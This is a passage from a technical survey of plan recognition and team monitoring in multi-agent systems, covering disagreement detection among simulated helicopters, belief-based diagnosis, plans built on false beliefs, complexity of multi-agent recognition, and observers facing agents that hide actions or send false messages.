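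An outside observer can't get the same guarantee by watching the key agents, because it doesn't know any helicopter's plan for certain. If it chose the most coherent hypothesis, it would miss cases 4 and 5, just as the attacker does. It could still learn of these disagreements if the scout reported them, but it would then rely on messages from the team.

Theorem 4 also requires that every team member can see the key agents. Kaminka and Tambe consider this a strong requirement and planned to look for ways to relax it. They think observable partitioning is easier to achieve, because team members usually have different roles that look different from outside.

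If a pair of plans has no key agent, two team members can follow different plans while each sees the other doing what it expects. Designers can look for such pairs in advance. Kaminka and Tambe call the moments when one might arise "risky points" and suggest that the agents confirm their plan by radio at these points. A team could then stay silent for most of a mission and send messages only when watching is not enough.

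### A detected disagreement with a misidentified plan

In another mission, all three helicopters reached the waypoint. The scout then found the enemy and radioed the attackers to join it, but one attacker never received the message and stayed on the ground indefinitely while the other two helicopters continued the mission.

Five cases are possible at this stage. Both attackers may receive the message, either one may miss it, or both may miss it. In the fifth, the scout never finds the enemy and so sends no message. Kaminka and Tambe tested what the scout would conclude in each case if it chose the most coherent hypothesis:

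| What happened | True plans (attacker, attacker, scout) | Scout's hypothesis | Disagreement detected? | Correct diagnosis? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both attackers got the message | J, J, J | J, J, J | None to detect | Not needed |
| The first attacker missed it | W, J, J | W, J, J | Yes | Yes |
| The second attacker missed it | J, W, J | J, W, J | Yes | Yes |
| Neither attacker got it | W, W, J | H, H, J | Yes | No |
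| The scout never found the enemy | W, W, W | W, W, W | None to detect | Not needed |

In the fourth case, the attackers are still waiting for the scout (W), but their behaviour would also fit an order to halt (H). The hypotheses W, W, J and H, H, J have the same coherence level, and the scout happens to pick the wrong one. It still detects the disagreement, because neither W nor H is its own plan, J.

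This works because the second of the three questions can need less evidence than the first. A member that chooses the most coherent hypothesis reports a disagreement exactly when at least one teammate's behaviour doesn't fit the member's own plan. It only has to rule out that plan for the teammate, without working out which other plan the teammate is following.

But the scout needs to know the cause of the disagreement to repair it. If the scout believes the attackers are following H, it will conclude that headquarters has ordered them to land. It may then wait for the order to be lifted instead of resending its message. In Kaminka and Tambe's experiments, diagnosis failed whenever the chosen hypothesis was wrong.

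#### Agreement without progress

In the last row of the table, the scout searches forever for an enemy it can't find while the attackers wait for its signal. All three are following W, so there is no disagreement to detect, but the mission has stopped. To tell whether the team is succeeding, an observer has to monitor its progress separately, for example by comparing how long the search has lasted with how long it usually takes.

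Agreement on a team plan can also hide a failure at a lower level. In another of Kaminka and Tambe's examples, one of three helicopters failed to process its mission statement correctly and hovered over the base while the others left. All three had selected the same team plan, so comparing team plans revealed no problem. The stranded helicopter detected the failure only when it compared its own actions with those of a teammate in the same role.

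This second comparison lacks the guarantees available for team plans. Two agents in the same role can have good reasons to act differently, so a difference may not be a failure. Someone also has to decide, for each application, how similar their actions should be.

### Agents that should follow different plans

Agents sometimes fail by doing the same thing when they should act differently. In one version of the simulation, the helicopters hide behind a hill and are supposed to take turns rising and firing. In Kaminka and Tambe's football team, players belong to subteams such as defence and attack. An attacker that stays in its own half may have lost track of its role and joined the defenders' plan.

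When agents are supposed to follow different plans, the observer looks for plans that match, which reverses the first two theorems. The least coherent hypothesis now gives sound detection, because it includes a match only if the evidence leaves no alternative. The most coherent hypothesis gives complete detection, because it includes every match the evidence allows. Both results still require that the observer never rule out the true plans.

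It is harder to reverse Theorem 4 and show that two agents are following the same plan. A key agent shows that two plans differ because its behaviour can't belong to both. But agents that behave alike may be following the same plan or different plans that look the same. Kaminka and Tambe left this problem for later work.

### How long disagreements last

Agents rarely change plans at exactly the same moment, so even a good team disagrees briefly at many transitions. An observer who treated each disagreement as a serious failure would interrupt the team constantly. Measuring how long the team takes to agree again can be more useful.

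Kaminka and Tambe measured how long players in simulated football matches took to agree on a team plan. They used complete records of each player's plans, so they didn't have to infer anything. A disagreement starts when one player selects a new team plan and ends when all members of the subteam have the same plan again. The average time to agreement is the average length of these disagreements. It would be 0 for a perfectly synchronised team and 6,000 ticks, the length of a whole match, for a team that never agreed.

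They compared their 1997 and 1998 teams against the same opponent, with and without messages between players:

| Subteam | Ticks to agreement with messages | Ticks to agreement without messages |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 goalkeeper and close defenders | 5.8 | 32.8 |
| 1997 defenders | 6.8 | 57.5 |
| 1998 goalkeeper and close defenders | 3.7 | 13.3 |
| 1998 defenders | 4.0 | 13.0 |

Without messages, every subteam took longer to agree, but the delay was much smaller for the 1998 team. Kaminka and Tambe attribute this to its players perceiving the game better. Players who see the same ball in the same place can often choose the same plan without communicating.

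The scores give weaker support for this explanation. Turning off messages increased the average margin of defeat from 3.38 to 4.36 goals for the 1997 team and from 1.53 to 2.13 for the 1998 team. Only the first change was statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the 1997 team suffered more, and the two changes are fairly similar in size.

### Diagnosing the cause of a disagreement

An agent that detects a disagreement still has to find out what caused it. Kaminka and Tambe did this by inferring what each agent believed from the conditions for starting and ending its plan. For the attacker that flew past the waypoint, the reasoning is:

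1. The attacker is still following F, which ends when it sees the enemy, detects the waypoint or receives an order to halt. It knows that it believes none of these things has happened.
2. It infers that the other attacker has switched to W, which starts when a helicopter detects the waypoint. The other attacker must therefore believe that they have reached it.
3. The two beliefs about the waypoint contradict each other, which explains the different plans.

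The attacker can then accept its teammate's belief and land, or negotiate with the teammate about whether they have reached the waypoint. The contradiction alone doesn't show which helicopter has the faulty sensor.

This reasoning depends on identifying the teammate's plan correctly, and Kalech and Kaminka report in *On the Design of Social Diagnosis Algorithms for Multi-Agent Teams* that it often fails. In their example, four robots are carrying a table. One puts its end down while the others keep holding theirs up, so all of them can see that they disagree. To resolve the disagreement, they need to discover that one robot believes the table has arrived and the others do not.

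*On the Design of Coordination Diagnosis Algorithms for Teams of Situated Agents* (Kalech and Kaminka, 2007) compares ways for agents to find their conflicting beliefs by communicating. In some, every agent reports the beliefs connected with its current plan. In others, the diagnosing agent works out which beliefs would fit each teammate's behaviour, then asks questions to decide between them.

It prefers questions that divide the remaining possibilities most evenly, as a good player of "twenty questions" would. Suppose an attacker has landed and sees the scout flying. Either the scout has not found the waypoint, or it has found the waypoint but not the enemy. The attacker can find out which is true with one question about the waypoint. The scout would not need to ask anything, because the attackers' landing already shows that they have detected the waypoint.

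The agents can send fewer messages if the one that expects to need the fewest questions makes the diagnosis. They can choose this agent without discussion if each one simulates what all the others would infer and ask. If there is a tie, they choose the agent with the lowest identification number. To reach the same answer, all the agents must see the same behaviour and use the same procedure.

Kalech and Kaminka tested six methods on about 33,000 simulated failures each, in teams of 2 to 36 agents. In one failure, eight of nineteen attackers detected the waypoint and landed, while the rest flew on with the scout:

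| Who makes the diagnosis | How it learns the others' beliefs | Messages about beliefs | Messages announcing the failure | Longest running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every agent | Reports | 912 | 380 | 2 ms |
| Every agent that detected the failure | Questions | 608 | 0 | 23 ms |
| One agent chosen in advance | Reports | 46 | 380 | 2 ms |
| One agent chosen in advance | Questions | 31 | 380 | 25 ms |
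| The agent expected to ask least | Questions | 30 | 380 | 25 ms |
| The agent expected to ask least | Reports | 46 | 380 | 21 ms |

Across team sizes, letting one agent make the diagnosis saved far more messages than replacing reports with questions. The number of messages grew roughly in proportion to team size with one diagnosing agent, but much faster with several. Asking questions saved some further messages but required more computation, because the diagnosing agent had to reason about what its teammates might believe.

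These comparisons leave out the messages that announce a failure, which Kalech and Kaminka consider negligible, but in this example they are a large share of the total. With the announcements included, the method with the fewest messages needs 410, compared with 608 if every agent that detected the failure asks its own questions. That saves about a third of the messages, compared with 95% when only belief messages are counted. There are so many announcements because each of the 20 agents informs the 19 others separately, so a single broadcast would eliminate most of them.

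Centralising the work helps with diagnosis but not with detection. Each agent detects a disagreement by comparing its teammates' behaviour with its own plan, which it already knows, so distributing detection requires no messages. In diagnosis, several agents may ask for the same information, and each needs its own answers.

Detection and diagnosis also fail in different circumstances. If their radios are broken, the helicopters can still detect a disagreement by watching one another, but they can't exchange reports or questions to diagnose it. An attacker that missed the scout's call to join it may well miss the scout's question about why it has not come. Diagnosis also depends on honest answers and on the diagnosing agent knowing which beliefs lead to which plans. In the earlier of the two studies, the program could find contradictions only between beliefs that directly start or end a plan,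 and could not trace them back through a longer chain of reasoning.

A follow-up, *Coordination diagnostic algorithms for teams of situated agents* (2011), reduces the work of diagnosing large teams. It uses quick but inaccurate behaviour recognition to find the beliefs most likely to conflict, then diagnoses only a few representative agents. With the twenty helicopters, diagnosing one that landed and one that flew on might be enough, provided that all the helicopters in each group had acted for the same reason.

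## What happens when the observer's list of plans or teams is wrong?

The guarantees in the previous section fail if an agent's true plan is missing from the observer's library. Most of the methods described so far assume that the observer and the observed agent know the same plans and agree about what each action does. The methods for teams also need a correct list of who belongs to which team.

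### Plans that rest on false beliefs

Pollack (1986), in *A Model of Plan Inference That Distinguishes Between the Beliefs of Actors and Observers*, objected that agents often act on plans that the observer knows will fail. She was writing about programs that infer a user's plan to answer the user's questions. A typical rule in one of the first such programs, by James Allen, was that if an agent wants a condition to hold, and the condition is a precondition of an action, the agent may want to perform that action. Pollack asked who believes that the condition is a precondition. If only the observer does, the agent may have no such plan, so the observer needs some way to find out whether the agent believes it. Allen's program used a single set of beliefs about actions for both the observer and the agent.

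Pollack therefore defined a plan as a set of beliefs and intentions. An agent has a plan to achieve a goal by certain actions if he:

1. believes that he can perform each action;
2. believes that performing them will achieve the goal;
3. believes that each action plays a part in this;
4. intends to perform the actions, to achieve the goal by performing them, and for each to play its part.

In one of Pollack's examples, she wants to know how her friend Kathy is feeling, so she plans to call the hospital and ask for Kathy's room. If Kathy has already gone home, the call won't achieve the goal, but Pollack still has a plan. The definition at the start of this report requires the goal to hold at the end, so under that definition she would have no plan. An observer who listed only plans that work would have no explanation for the call.

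#### The file that Tom can read

In Pollack's main example, a computer user wants to stop Tom from reading his mail file and asks how to set the file's permissions so that only the faculty can read it. The observer knows this won't work, because Tom is the system manager and file permissions don't apply to him.

To explain the user's plan, the observer looks for a rule that he might believe. Pollack writes such rules as

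$$\text{CGEN}(\alpha, \beta, C),$$

which means that an action of type $\alpha$ brings about $\beta$ whenever condition $C$ holds. Here $\alpha$ is restricting a file to a group and $\beta$ is keeping a person out of it. The observer believes that $C$ has two parts: the person is not in the group, and the person is not the system manager. This gives her several possible explanations:

| What the user believes | What the observer should tell him |
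|---|---|
| The right rule, but he doesn't know that Tom is the system manager | Tom is the system manager |
| Tom is the system manager, but the user's rule leaves out the second part of $C$ | Permissions don't apply to the system manager |
| Both mistakes | Both facts |

To find the second explanation, the observer takes a rule she believes and removes one of its conditions. A rule with $m$ conditions has $m$ such variants, or $2^m - 1$ if the user may have overlooked more than one condition. With ten conditions, there are 1,023 possible misunderstandings of the rule. The observer therefore needs some idea of which mistakes people usually make, and Pollack suggests adding rules for typical misconceptions.

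Suppose instead that Tom is a member of the faculty and the user knows it. Pollack calls this query incoherent, because the observer has no basis for attributing to the user any belief that would make sense of his plan. She compares it to asking how to stand on your head because you want to talk to Kathy. But her rule for removing conditions, applied mechanically, would explain the query about Tom. The observer could remove the first part of $C$ and conclude that the user thinks faculty permission keeps out the faculty. To call the query incoherent, Pollack has to judge that he couldn't believe this.

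Pollack's program, SPIRIT, demonstrated the method on a few examples about computer mail. It assumed that its own beliefs were complete and correct, so it attributed every discrepancy to the user. But *Resolving Misconceptions about the Plans of Agents via Theory of Mind*, by Shvo, Klassen and McIlraith, notes that agents can also be wrong about whether other agents' plans will work. If Kathy had gone back into hospital that morning, an observer who hadn't heard would wrongly tell the caller not to bother. After SPIRIT, Konolige and Pollack's *Ascribing Plans to Agents* treated plan recognition as weighing arguments, so that the observer can state why she prefers one account of an agent's beliefs and intentions to another.

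### Partial knowledge between collaborators

In *An Algorithm for Plan Recognition in Collaborative Discourse*, Lochbaum (1991) wanted a method that did not assume that either party's knowledge was correct or complete. The method builds on SharedPlans, the theory of collaboration from the previous section. The observer is now a partner in the task and tries to work out how each action the other partner mentions contributes to their common goal.

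In Lochbaum's example, Joe and Pam want to lift a piano. Pam's recipe is for two people to lift the foot end and the keyboard end at the same time.

1. Joe says that on the count of three he will pick up the foot end. Pam searches her recipes for lifting a piano and finds that action in this one.
2. She fills in what follows. Somebody, $G$, must lift the keyboard end at the same moment, and Joe and $G$ together must make two people: $|\{\text{Joe}\} \cup G| = 2$.
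3. Joe tells Pam to pick up the keyboard end. She combines this with what she already has, sets $G$ to herself, and finds that the condition holds.

If Joe had offered to lift both ends himself, $G$ would be Joe and the condition would fail, since he is only one person. Pam could then infer that Joe's beliefs about lifting pianos differ from hers. She might ask him about it, but Lochbaum's algorithm first discards the failed recipe and tries her others.

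The algorithm searches only Pam's own recipes. If Joe says he will fetch a dolly and Pam doesn't know that a piano can be moved on wheels, none of her recipes will explain his action. She then knows that she is missing something and can ask him. A keyhole observer usually can't ask, and she can't assume, as Pam does, that every action serves one known goal. Lochbaum was still implementing the algorithm when she published it, and she reports no experiments.

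### Planning from the agent's point of view

An observer who uses a planner can give it the agent's beliefs instead of her own and see what plan it produces, so she doesn't need a recipe for every mistake. Shvo, Klassen and colleagues do this in *Epistemic Plan Recognition* (2020) with epistemic planners, which track what each agent believes as well as what is true.

Their example is Alice, who is taking a cake to a party at Address 1 but believes that it is at Address 2. An ordinary planner would find that going to Address 2 does nothing to get the cake to the party. Shvo and colleagues therefore replace each candidate goal $G$ with

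$$B_{\text{Alice}}\,G,$$

which means that Alice believes $G$. Going to Address 2 achieves this, since she will think she has arrived. The rest of the method is Ramírez and Geffner's comparison of plan costs.

Shvo and colleagues call a plan ill-formed if it would achieve the goal according to the agent's beliefs but not the observer's. For example, if Alice's plan relies on a wrong address, an observer who wants to help can give her the right one. A plan is incoherent if it would fail according to both sets of beliefs. In that case, the observer should suspect that she is wrong about what Alice believes, and look for more information before offering advice.

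The method can also recognise goals about beliefs. If Alice hides the cake in a dark bag, she may want to get it to the party without her friend Eve finding out. The bag makes no difference to whether the cake arrives, so an observer who considered only physical goals could not explain why she used it.

#### How much the agent's beliefs matter

In one experiment, Eve needs help and sets off across a grid towards the place where she believes Alice is. Alice has moved without her knowledge. Shvo and colleagues gave one observer correct information about Eve's beliefs, while the other assumed that Eve knew where Alice had gone. They counted how often each observer ranked Eve's true destination as the most probable in 20 problems:

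| What the observer assumes | 10% of actions seen | 30% of actions seen |
|---|---|---|
| Eve doesn't know that Alice has moved | 90% | 100% |
| Eve knows that Alice has moved | 10% | 15% |

The researchers told the first observer about Eve's false belief, so the observer did not have to discover it. The experiment therefore measures how much this information helps, but provides little evidence about how easily an observer could get it.

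An observer who is unsure what Eve believes can treat the belief $b$ as one more unknown:

$$P(O \mid G) = \sum_b P(O \mid G, b)\,P(b \mid G).$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an observer thinks there is an 80% chance that Eve is looking for Alice and a 20% chance that she is looking for Bob. Bob is to the north, and Alice has moved from the north to the south. Eve has a 95% chance of walking towards the place where she believes her target is, and she walks north. If the observer is certain that Eve knows Alice has moved, the probability that she is looking for Alice falls to 17%. If the observer allows a 30% chance that Eve doesn't know, it falls to 57%.

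This flexibility lets almost any behaviour fit almost any goal if the agent's beliefs are strange enough. The observer therefore needs evidence about the beliefs themselves, such as whether Eve could have seen Alice leave.

#### What epistemic planning costs

Shvo and colleagues also tested goals such as getting a secret to some guests in a villa but not others. Each problem had seven candidate goals. With optimal plans and 10% of the actions visible, the true goal was among the most probable in at least 85% of problems. With 40% or more of the actions visible, the true goal was always among the most probable, as long as the planner finished in time.

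Running time depended heavily on the planner and on how deeply the beliefs were nested. In the smallest villa, one planner took about two seconds for beliefs about facts and over nine minutes for beliefs about beliefs about beliefs. Another took less than half a second for both, but reached the 30-minute limit on larger problems when every action was visible. A version of the first planner that accepted inefficient plans was faster, but its answers included the true goal only 32% to 37% of the time when 10% of the actions were visible. Epistemic planning is undecidable in its most general form, so no program can always determine whether a plan exists.

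### Plans missing from the library

An agent with accurate beliefs can also follow a plan that isn't on the observer's list. A probabilistic recogniser then divides all the probability among the listed plans, however badly they fit the observations.

The neighbour from the first section shows how misleading this can be. The observer's library contains pasta, eggs and sterilising jars, with priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, but the neighbour is dyeing a shirt. He does three things that cooks almost never do, such as tipping half a kilo of salt into the pot. Suppose each of these actions has a probability of 0.001 if he is making pasta, 0.0005 if he is cooking eggs and 0.0001 if he is sterilising jars.

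The observer could add a fourth hypothesis, "none of these", with a prior of 0.02. This hypothesis doesn't specify what he is doing, but the observer still needs a probability for each action under it. A crude choice is to treat every action as equally likely, so if there are 200 things he could do in the kitchen, each gets 0.005.

| Strange actions seen | Pasta, known plans only | Pasta, with "none of these" added | "None of these" |
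|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 59% | 2% |
| 1 | 79% | 70% | 12% |
| 2 | 89% | 51% | 43% |
| 3 | 94% | 19% | 80% |

Without the extra hypothesis, each action that a pasta cook would almost never take makes the observer more confident in pasta, because the other known plans fit even worse. The same thing happened in the earlier example of the agent that wandered in a circle. Adding the hypothesis "none of these" corrects this after three strange actions, but an ordinary action with a probability of 0.5 under pasta would quickly make that hypothesis improbable again.

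The result depends on how many alternatives she thinks he has. If she counted 2,000 possible actions instead of 200, each would have a probability of 0.0005 under "none of these". The strange actions would then be less likely under "none of these" than under pasta, so they would never make her doubt her library. She also wouldn't notice that a plan was missing from her library if it looked like one she knew. If the neighbour had only filled a pot and heated it, she couldn't have told whether he was preparing a dye bath or dinner.

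Methods that don't use probabilities fail differently. If no plan in her library included an observed action, Kautz's observer would reach a contradiction, and Lochbaum's algorithm would run out of recipes. In both cases, the observer at least learns that something is wrong. But if each action appears in some listed plan, Kautz's observer will explain an unknown plan as a combination of known ones. Goldman and colleagues allowed some actions to happen for their own sake. This avoids forcing every stray action into a plan, but could make an observer dismiss the first steps of an unfamiliar plan as idle behaviour.

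#### Adding new plans

An observer who has recognised that a plan is missing may want to add it. If she sees the neighbour dye several shirts, she can list the steps he takes each time. To learn their order, she can keep only the constraints that held on every occasion. Two steps that he does in either order with equal probability will nevertheless appear in the same order on all of $r$ occasions with probability

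$$2^{1-r}.$$

Ten unordered steps form 45 pairs. After five shirts, the observer will on average have learned roughly three ordering constraints that don't exist, and she might then fail to recognise the plan on the sixth. After ten shirts, the average falls below 0.1. She can learn all this without knowing what the plan is for, so she may be able to predict his next step and still not know his goal.

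A library learned from behaviour also includes the agents' mistakes. This helps the observer recognise the same mistakes next time, but to know that they are mistakes, she needs a separate model of what the actions really do, like the rule about file permissions in Pollack's example.

An observer with a complete list of plans may still have to learn how much weight to give each one. In *The Complexity of Multi-Agent Plan Recognition*, Banerjee, Lyle and Kraemer (2015) found that adjusting these weights after feedback is easy for a single agent but NP-hard when the number of agents can vary. Much of the difficulty comes from figuring out which agents are working together.

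### When the list of teams is wrong

Overseer's list of teams was fixed. Suppose a commander moves one helicopter from the transports to the escorts and nobody updates the list. When the helicopter announces "escort operations", YOYO* searches only the plans that transports may start, so it can't interpret the message correctly. If the helicopter instead announces a plan that both subteams have, YOYO* updates its estimate of what the transports are doing, though they may be doing something else.

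An outdated team list also causes errors in disagreement detection. A detector with the old list still treats the helicopter as a transport, so it reports a failure that hasn't happened when the helicopter doesn't follow the transports' plan. It also never compares the helicopter with its new teammates, so it can miss a real disagreement among the escorts. Theorem 1's guarantee against false alarms doesn't cover these cases because it applies only to agents that really are a team.

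#### Assigning agents to teams and teams to plans

*Multi-Agent Plan Recognition* (Banerjee, Kraemer and Lyle, 2010) defines the problem for an observer who has no list of teams. She has a table of the actions that $n$ agents took over $T$ time steps, with one column per agent and one row per step. Her library contains team plans, which are smaller tables in the same layout.

A plan occurs in the observations if the observer can find its entries in consecutive rows and in some choice of columns. The columns needn't be next to each other, since any agents can form a team. She then looks for a set of occurrences that covers every observed action exactly once. Each plan $l$ has a value $v(l)$, and she wants the set $S$ with the highest total,

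$$\sum_{l \in S} v(l).$$

In Banerjee and colleagues' example, four agents act for four steps, which makes 16 actions. In the first step, agents 1 and 2 carry out a joint plan and agent 4 acts alone. Agent 4 then joins agents 1 and 2 in a plan that takes the remaining three steps. Agent 3 works alone and carries out the same two-step plan twice. These plans cover 2, 1, 9 and 4 actions respectively, so every action has exactly one explanation.

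Because the plans must cover everything exactly once, there is no solution if one agent takes one action that fits no plan, even if the library explains the other 15 perfectly. The observer could avoid this by adding, for every possible action, a one-agent, one-step plan with a very low value, which would serve as a "none of these" option.

#### Why teams are harder than individuals

For a single agent, the observer only has to cut one sequence of actions into known plans. Let $V(t)$ be the best total value for the first $t$ actions, with $V(0) = 0$. Then

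$$V(t) = \max_{l}\,\bigl[V(t - |l|) + v(l)\bigr],$$

where $l$ ranges over the plans that match the actions ending at step $t$, and $|l|$ is the length of the plan. The observer works forward from the first action, so the time is polynomial in the number of actions and plans. This doesn't contradict Vilain's finding that single-agent recognition is NP-complete. Banerjee and colleagues write out every permitted order of steps as a separate plan, which can make the library exponentially larger.

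With several agents, the problem remains NP-complete even when the library is written out in full. Dividing the agents into teams at a single time step is already the exact cover problem, which is NP-complete. Suppose nine agents each do something different, and the library lists many possible teams of three. The observer has to choose three listed teams that together include each agent exactly once. Each choice rules out every other team that shares a member with it, and she may discover only at the end that the last three agents don't form a listed team.

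Banerjee and colleagues showed in 2015 that the problem can be solved in polynomial time for any fixed number of agents, but it may still be impractical with many agents. The observer could extend the formula for $V$ by recording how far she has explained each agent's actions, but this gives up to $(T+1)^n$ combinations. For 100 steps, that is about 10,000 with two agents and $10^{20}$ with ten.

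#### Searching for the best assignment

The 2010 method lists every occurrence of every plan, then searches with a procedure by the computer scientist Donald Knuth:

1. Choose the observed action that the fewest occurrences cover.
2. Try one of those occurrences, and remove all others that overlap with it.
3. Repeat until every action has an explanation, or until some action has none left.
4. Go back and try the alternatives.

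To save time, Banerjee and colleagues abandon a branch if it can't beat the best solution so far. They check this by adding the value of the plans already chosen to an upper limit on the value of the rest. To get that limit, they find the most valuable plan that could cover each unexplained action and add up those values. The limit is quick to compute but loose, because it can count a plan that covers nine actions nine times.

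They report that this avoids a significant part of the search. But just listing the occurrences can take too long, so *Branch and Price for Multi-Agent Plan Recognition* (Banerjee and Kraemer, 2011) generates them only when the search requires them. This method outperformed a recent pruning algorithm on a multi-agent version of the blocks problems and on intrusion detection.

Other researchers have tried to do without a plan library or a perfect record of observations. *Multi-Agent Plan Recognition as Planning (MAPRAP)* uses a planner to recognise teams. In blocks problems it computed an average of 1.05 plans per goal at each time step, compared with 0.56 for single agents. Shvo, Sohrabi and McIlraith, in *An AI Planning-Based Approach to the Multi-Agent Plan Recognition Problem*, also use planning and address unreliable and missing observations. *Broadening the Scope of Multi-Agent Plan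 Recognition* drops the assumption that all the agents share the same beliefs, which applies Pollack's objection to teams.

### Teams that split and merge

Sometimes the observer can see who is in each group but not why the groups change. In *Hypothesis Pruning and Ranking for Large Plan Recognition Problems*, Sukthankar and Sycara (2008) include these changes in the plan library. A SPLIT step divides a team into subteams with their own plans. A RECRUIT step makes a team wait until enough agents are free to join it. The observer can't see either step and has to infer it from changes in team size.

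With many groups and many plans, comparing every group with every plan is slow. Sukthankar and Sycara therefore build two look-up tables from the library before the agents act:

- The first table covers behaviour within one plan. For each pair of behaviours, it lists the plans in which the second can directly follow the first.
- The second table covers splits. For each pair of behaviours, it lists the subteam plans that can begin with the second behaviour just after the larger team has shown the first.

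In one of their examples, a team of six does B or C and then sends off two agents, whose own plan starts with X or Y. If the observer sees the team do C and then sees two members leave and do X, the second table returns this subteam plan. She can ignore every plan the table doesn't list for C followed by X.

Sukthankar and Sycara tested this on simulated scenarios with 100 agents, 20 randomly generated plans and about 12 groups acting at once. Recognition took an average of 0.14 seconds. Without the tables, the computation needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the library, but with both tables it stayed almost constant. The tables made little difference to accuracy, because the simulated behaviour was rarely ambiguous and even the slow method nearly always found the right plan.

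#### Ranking plans when observations are noisy

A single misread behaviour can make the tables eliminate the true plan. If the observer misreads 10% of behaviours, a sequence of ten contains at least one mistake 65% of the time, and that mistake may create a pair that the true plan doesn't allow. Missing a change of behaviour is less harmful here, since the tables eliminate a plan only when an observed pair doesn't fit it.

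For noisy observations, Sukthankar and Sycara therefore keep every plan and rank them by score. A plan's score rises with each observed pair that it can explain, so one mistake loses the plan a point instead of eliminating it. The observer then examines the plans from the highest score down.

They tested the ranking with a library of 100 plans and replaced up to half of the observed behaviours with random ones. Even under severe noise, the true plan ranked 5.2 on average. They conclude that the true plan reliably appears in the top ten, but this is doubtful at the highest noise level, where the standard deviation was 12.4, compared with 1.2 at 10% noise. A plan that ranked first nine times out of ten and 42nd the other time would have about the same average and spread as at the highest noise level, and an observer who checked only the top ten would miss it one time in ten.

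Sukthankar and Sycara argue that random plans may make the test harder than real use, because real plans have more distinctive sequences of behaviour. But the test was also easier in one way, because the program was always given the list of agents on each team. They suggest that an observer can often get this information by grouping agents that are physically close, or by assuming that agents with the same behaviour are on the same team. The second method can make mistakes, because it would group two strangers walking to the same station as a team.

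Their program also has no category for a team whose members disagree. If a team stops working together and later resumes, the program records an abandoned plan followed by a new one.

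## What changes when the observed agents know they are watched?

Agents that know they are watched make the observer's task harder only if they change their actions or messages because of her. Overseer had no defence against such changes, because Kaminka and colleagues assumed that the agents sent truthful messages and did not try to stop it from listening. These assumptions were reasonable, since the people who ran the team also installed Overseer. Without them, three of its main inferences fail.

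### Messages the observer can't trust

When an agent announces that it has started a plan, Overseer sets the probability of that plan to 1. If the agent may be lying, the announcement is only evidence, and the observer has to weigh it with Bayes' rule.

Suppose there is a 40% chance that a pilot has reached the landing zone. A pilot who has arrived announces it 90% of the time, and one who hasn't arrived sends the same message 10% of the time. Hearing the message raises the probability of arrival to 86%. If the pilot is equally likely to send the message whether or not it has arrived, the probability stays at 40%. Overseer's records of earlier runs can't be used to estimate how often a pilot falsely announces arrival, because the agents in those runs were honest.

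Silence also becomes harder to interpret. Suppose a flight lasts 60 ticks on average and an honest team always announces its end at once. While the observer hears nothing, she can be certain that the flight is still going on. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the team is hiding its messages from her. This possibility affects her estimate more as the silence continues. The probability that the flight is over is 15% after 60 silent ticks and 94% after 300.

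Overseer performed well when Kaminka and colleagues hid random messages from it, but this result doesn't apply to a team that wants privacy, because such a team would hide every copy of an announcement.

The third inference is from one team member to the rest. In YOYO*, an announcement by one transport pilot changes the estimates for every transport and escort. If a pilot deceives its own teammates with a false announcement, they will start the plan, and the observer will be wrong only about the sender. If the whole team knows that the announcement is false, the observer will be wrong about everyone.

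### Inferring what a hostile agent has hidden

An observer who can't rely on seeing everything can still look for gaps in what she has seen. Geib and Goldman (2001), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition for Hostile Agents*, extended the earlier model of pending sets, the actions an agent could take next, to agents that hide some of their actions. Their example is a hacker with three possible goals:

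- For theft, the hacker scans a system for weaknesses, breaks in, gains full control ("root" access), steals data and cleans up the traces.
- For vandalism, the hacker scans, breaks in, changes a web page and cleans up.
- To gather information, the hacker only scans.

The original model would fail as soon as the observer saw a break-in without a scan, because breaking in is not in the pending set until the hacker has scanned the system. Every hypothesis would then have a probability of zero. Geib and Goldman's program instead infers that an unobserved scan took place.

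It can also infer hidden actions from their effects. For example, cleaning up deletes the system's event logs, and the observer can see that the logs are gone even if she missed the deletion.

Suppose she sees a break-in and later finds the logs deleted, and the program allows for at most three unseen actions. The scan and the clean-up account for two of them. The program then considers what the third might be:

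| Third unseen action | Possible histories | Goals that fit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | Theft or vandalism |
| Another scan | 4 | Any two goals at once |
| Gaining root access, before or after the clean-up | 2 | Theft |
| Changing a web page, before or after the clean-up | 2 | Vandalism |

Theft and vandalism are equally likely, and a combination with information gathering is much less likely. The observer still can't tell which of the two main goals the hacker has, but she knows more about what has already happened than she saw directly in her two observations.

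When agents can hide their actions, failing to see an action is also weaker evidence that it didn't happen. Suppose theft and vandalism are equally likely, and a thief would have gained root access by now with probability 0.8, while a vandal never would. Seeing no such action lowers the probability of theft from 50% to 17% if the observer would certainly have noticed it, but only to 48% if she would notice it one time in ten. Geib and Goldman note that some actions are much harder to hide than others, and that the model can give each action its own probability of going undetected.

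The limit on unseen actions strongly affects what an observer can conclude. If she has seen only a break-in and the limit is two, she can rule out that the hacker has already stolen data, because stealing is the fourth step, but she can't rule it out if the limit is three. Geib and Goldman suggest replacing the fixed limit with a probability for each number of unseen actions.

Geib and Goldman also assume that every report is true and in the right order. They acknowledge that this assumption is doubtful with hostile agents, and propose adding an ordinary model of noisy observations. That would help with faulty sensors, but an opponent's false reports are not random errors. They do not claim that their program is efficient, and they support it with worked examples rather than measurements of how often it is right.

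### Suspicious and anomalous behaviour

The hacker example requires a library of hostile plans. An airport guard may not have one, because there are few recorded attacks to learn from. *Keyhole Adversarial Plan Recognition for Recognition of Suspicious and Anomalous Behavior* (Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka, 2014) therefore distinguishes two signs of a threat: suspicious behaviour, which matches a known bad plan, and anomalous behaviour, which matches no known normal plan.

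| | Test for suspicious behaviour | Test for anomalous behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| The library contains | Known bad plans | Known normal plans |
| Alarm | The behaviour fits a plan in the library | The behaviour fits no plan in the library |
| Typical false alarm | Innocent behaviour that resembles a bad plan | Harmless behaviour that nobody has listed |
| Typical miss | A bad plan that nobody has listed | A bad plan that looks normal |

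The neighbour who pours half a kilo of salt into a pot to dye a shirt would trigger the second test but not the first. A traveller who puts down a suitcase to tie a shoelace might trigger only the first.

#### Testing for anomalies

The anomaly test needs only a yes or no answer, so it can be very fast. Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka divided a floor plan into squares and stored the sequences of squares that people normally walked through. A new path was anomalous if it fitted none of these sequences. The designer has to choose how far a walker may stray outside a square, because the program flags normal walkers if the tolerance is too small and misses abnormal ones if it is too large.

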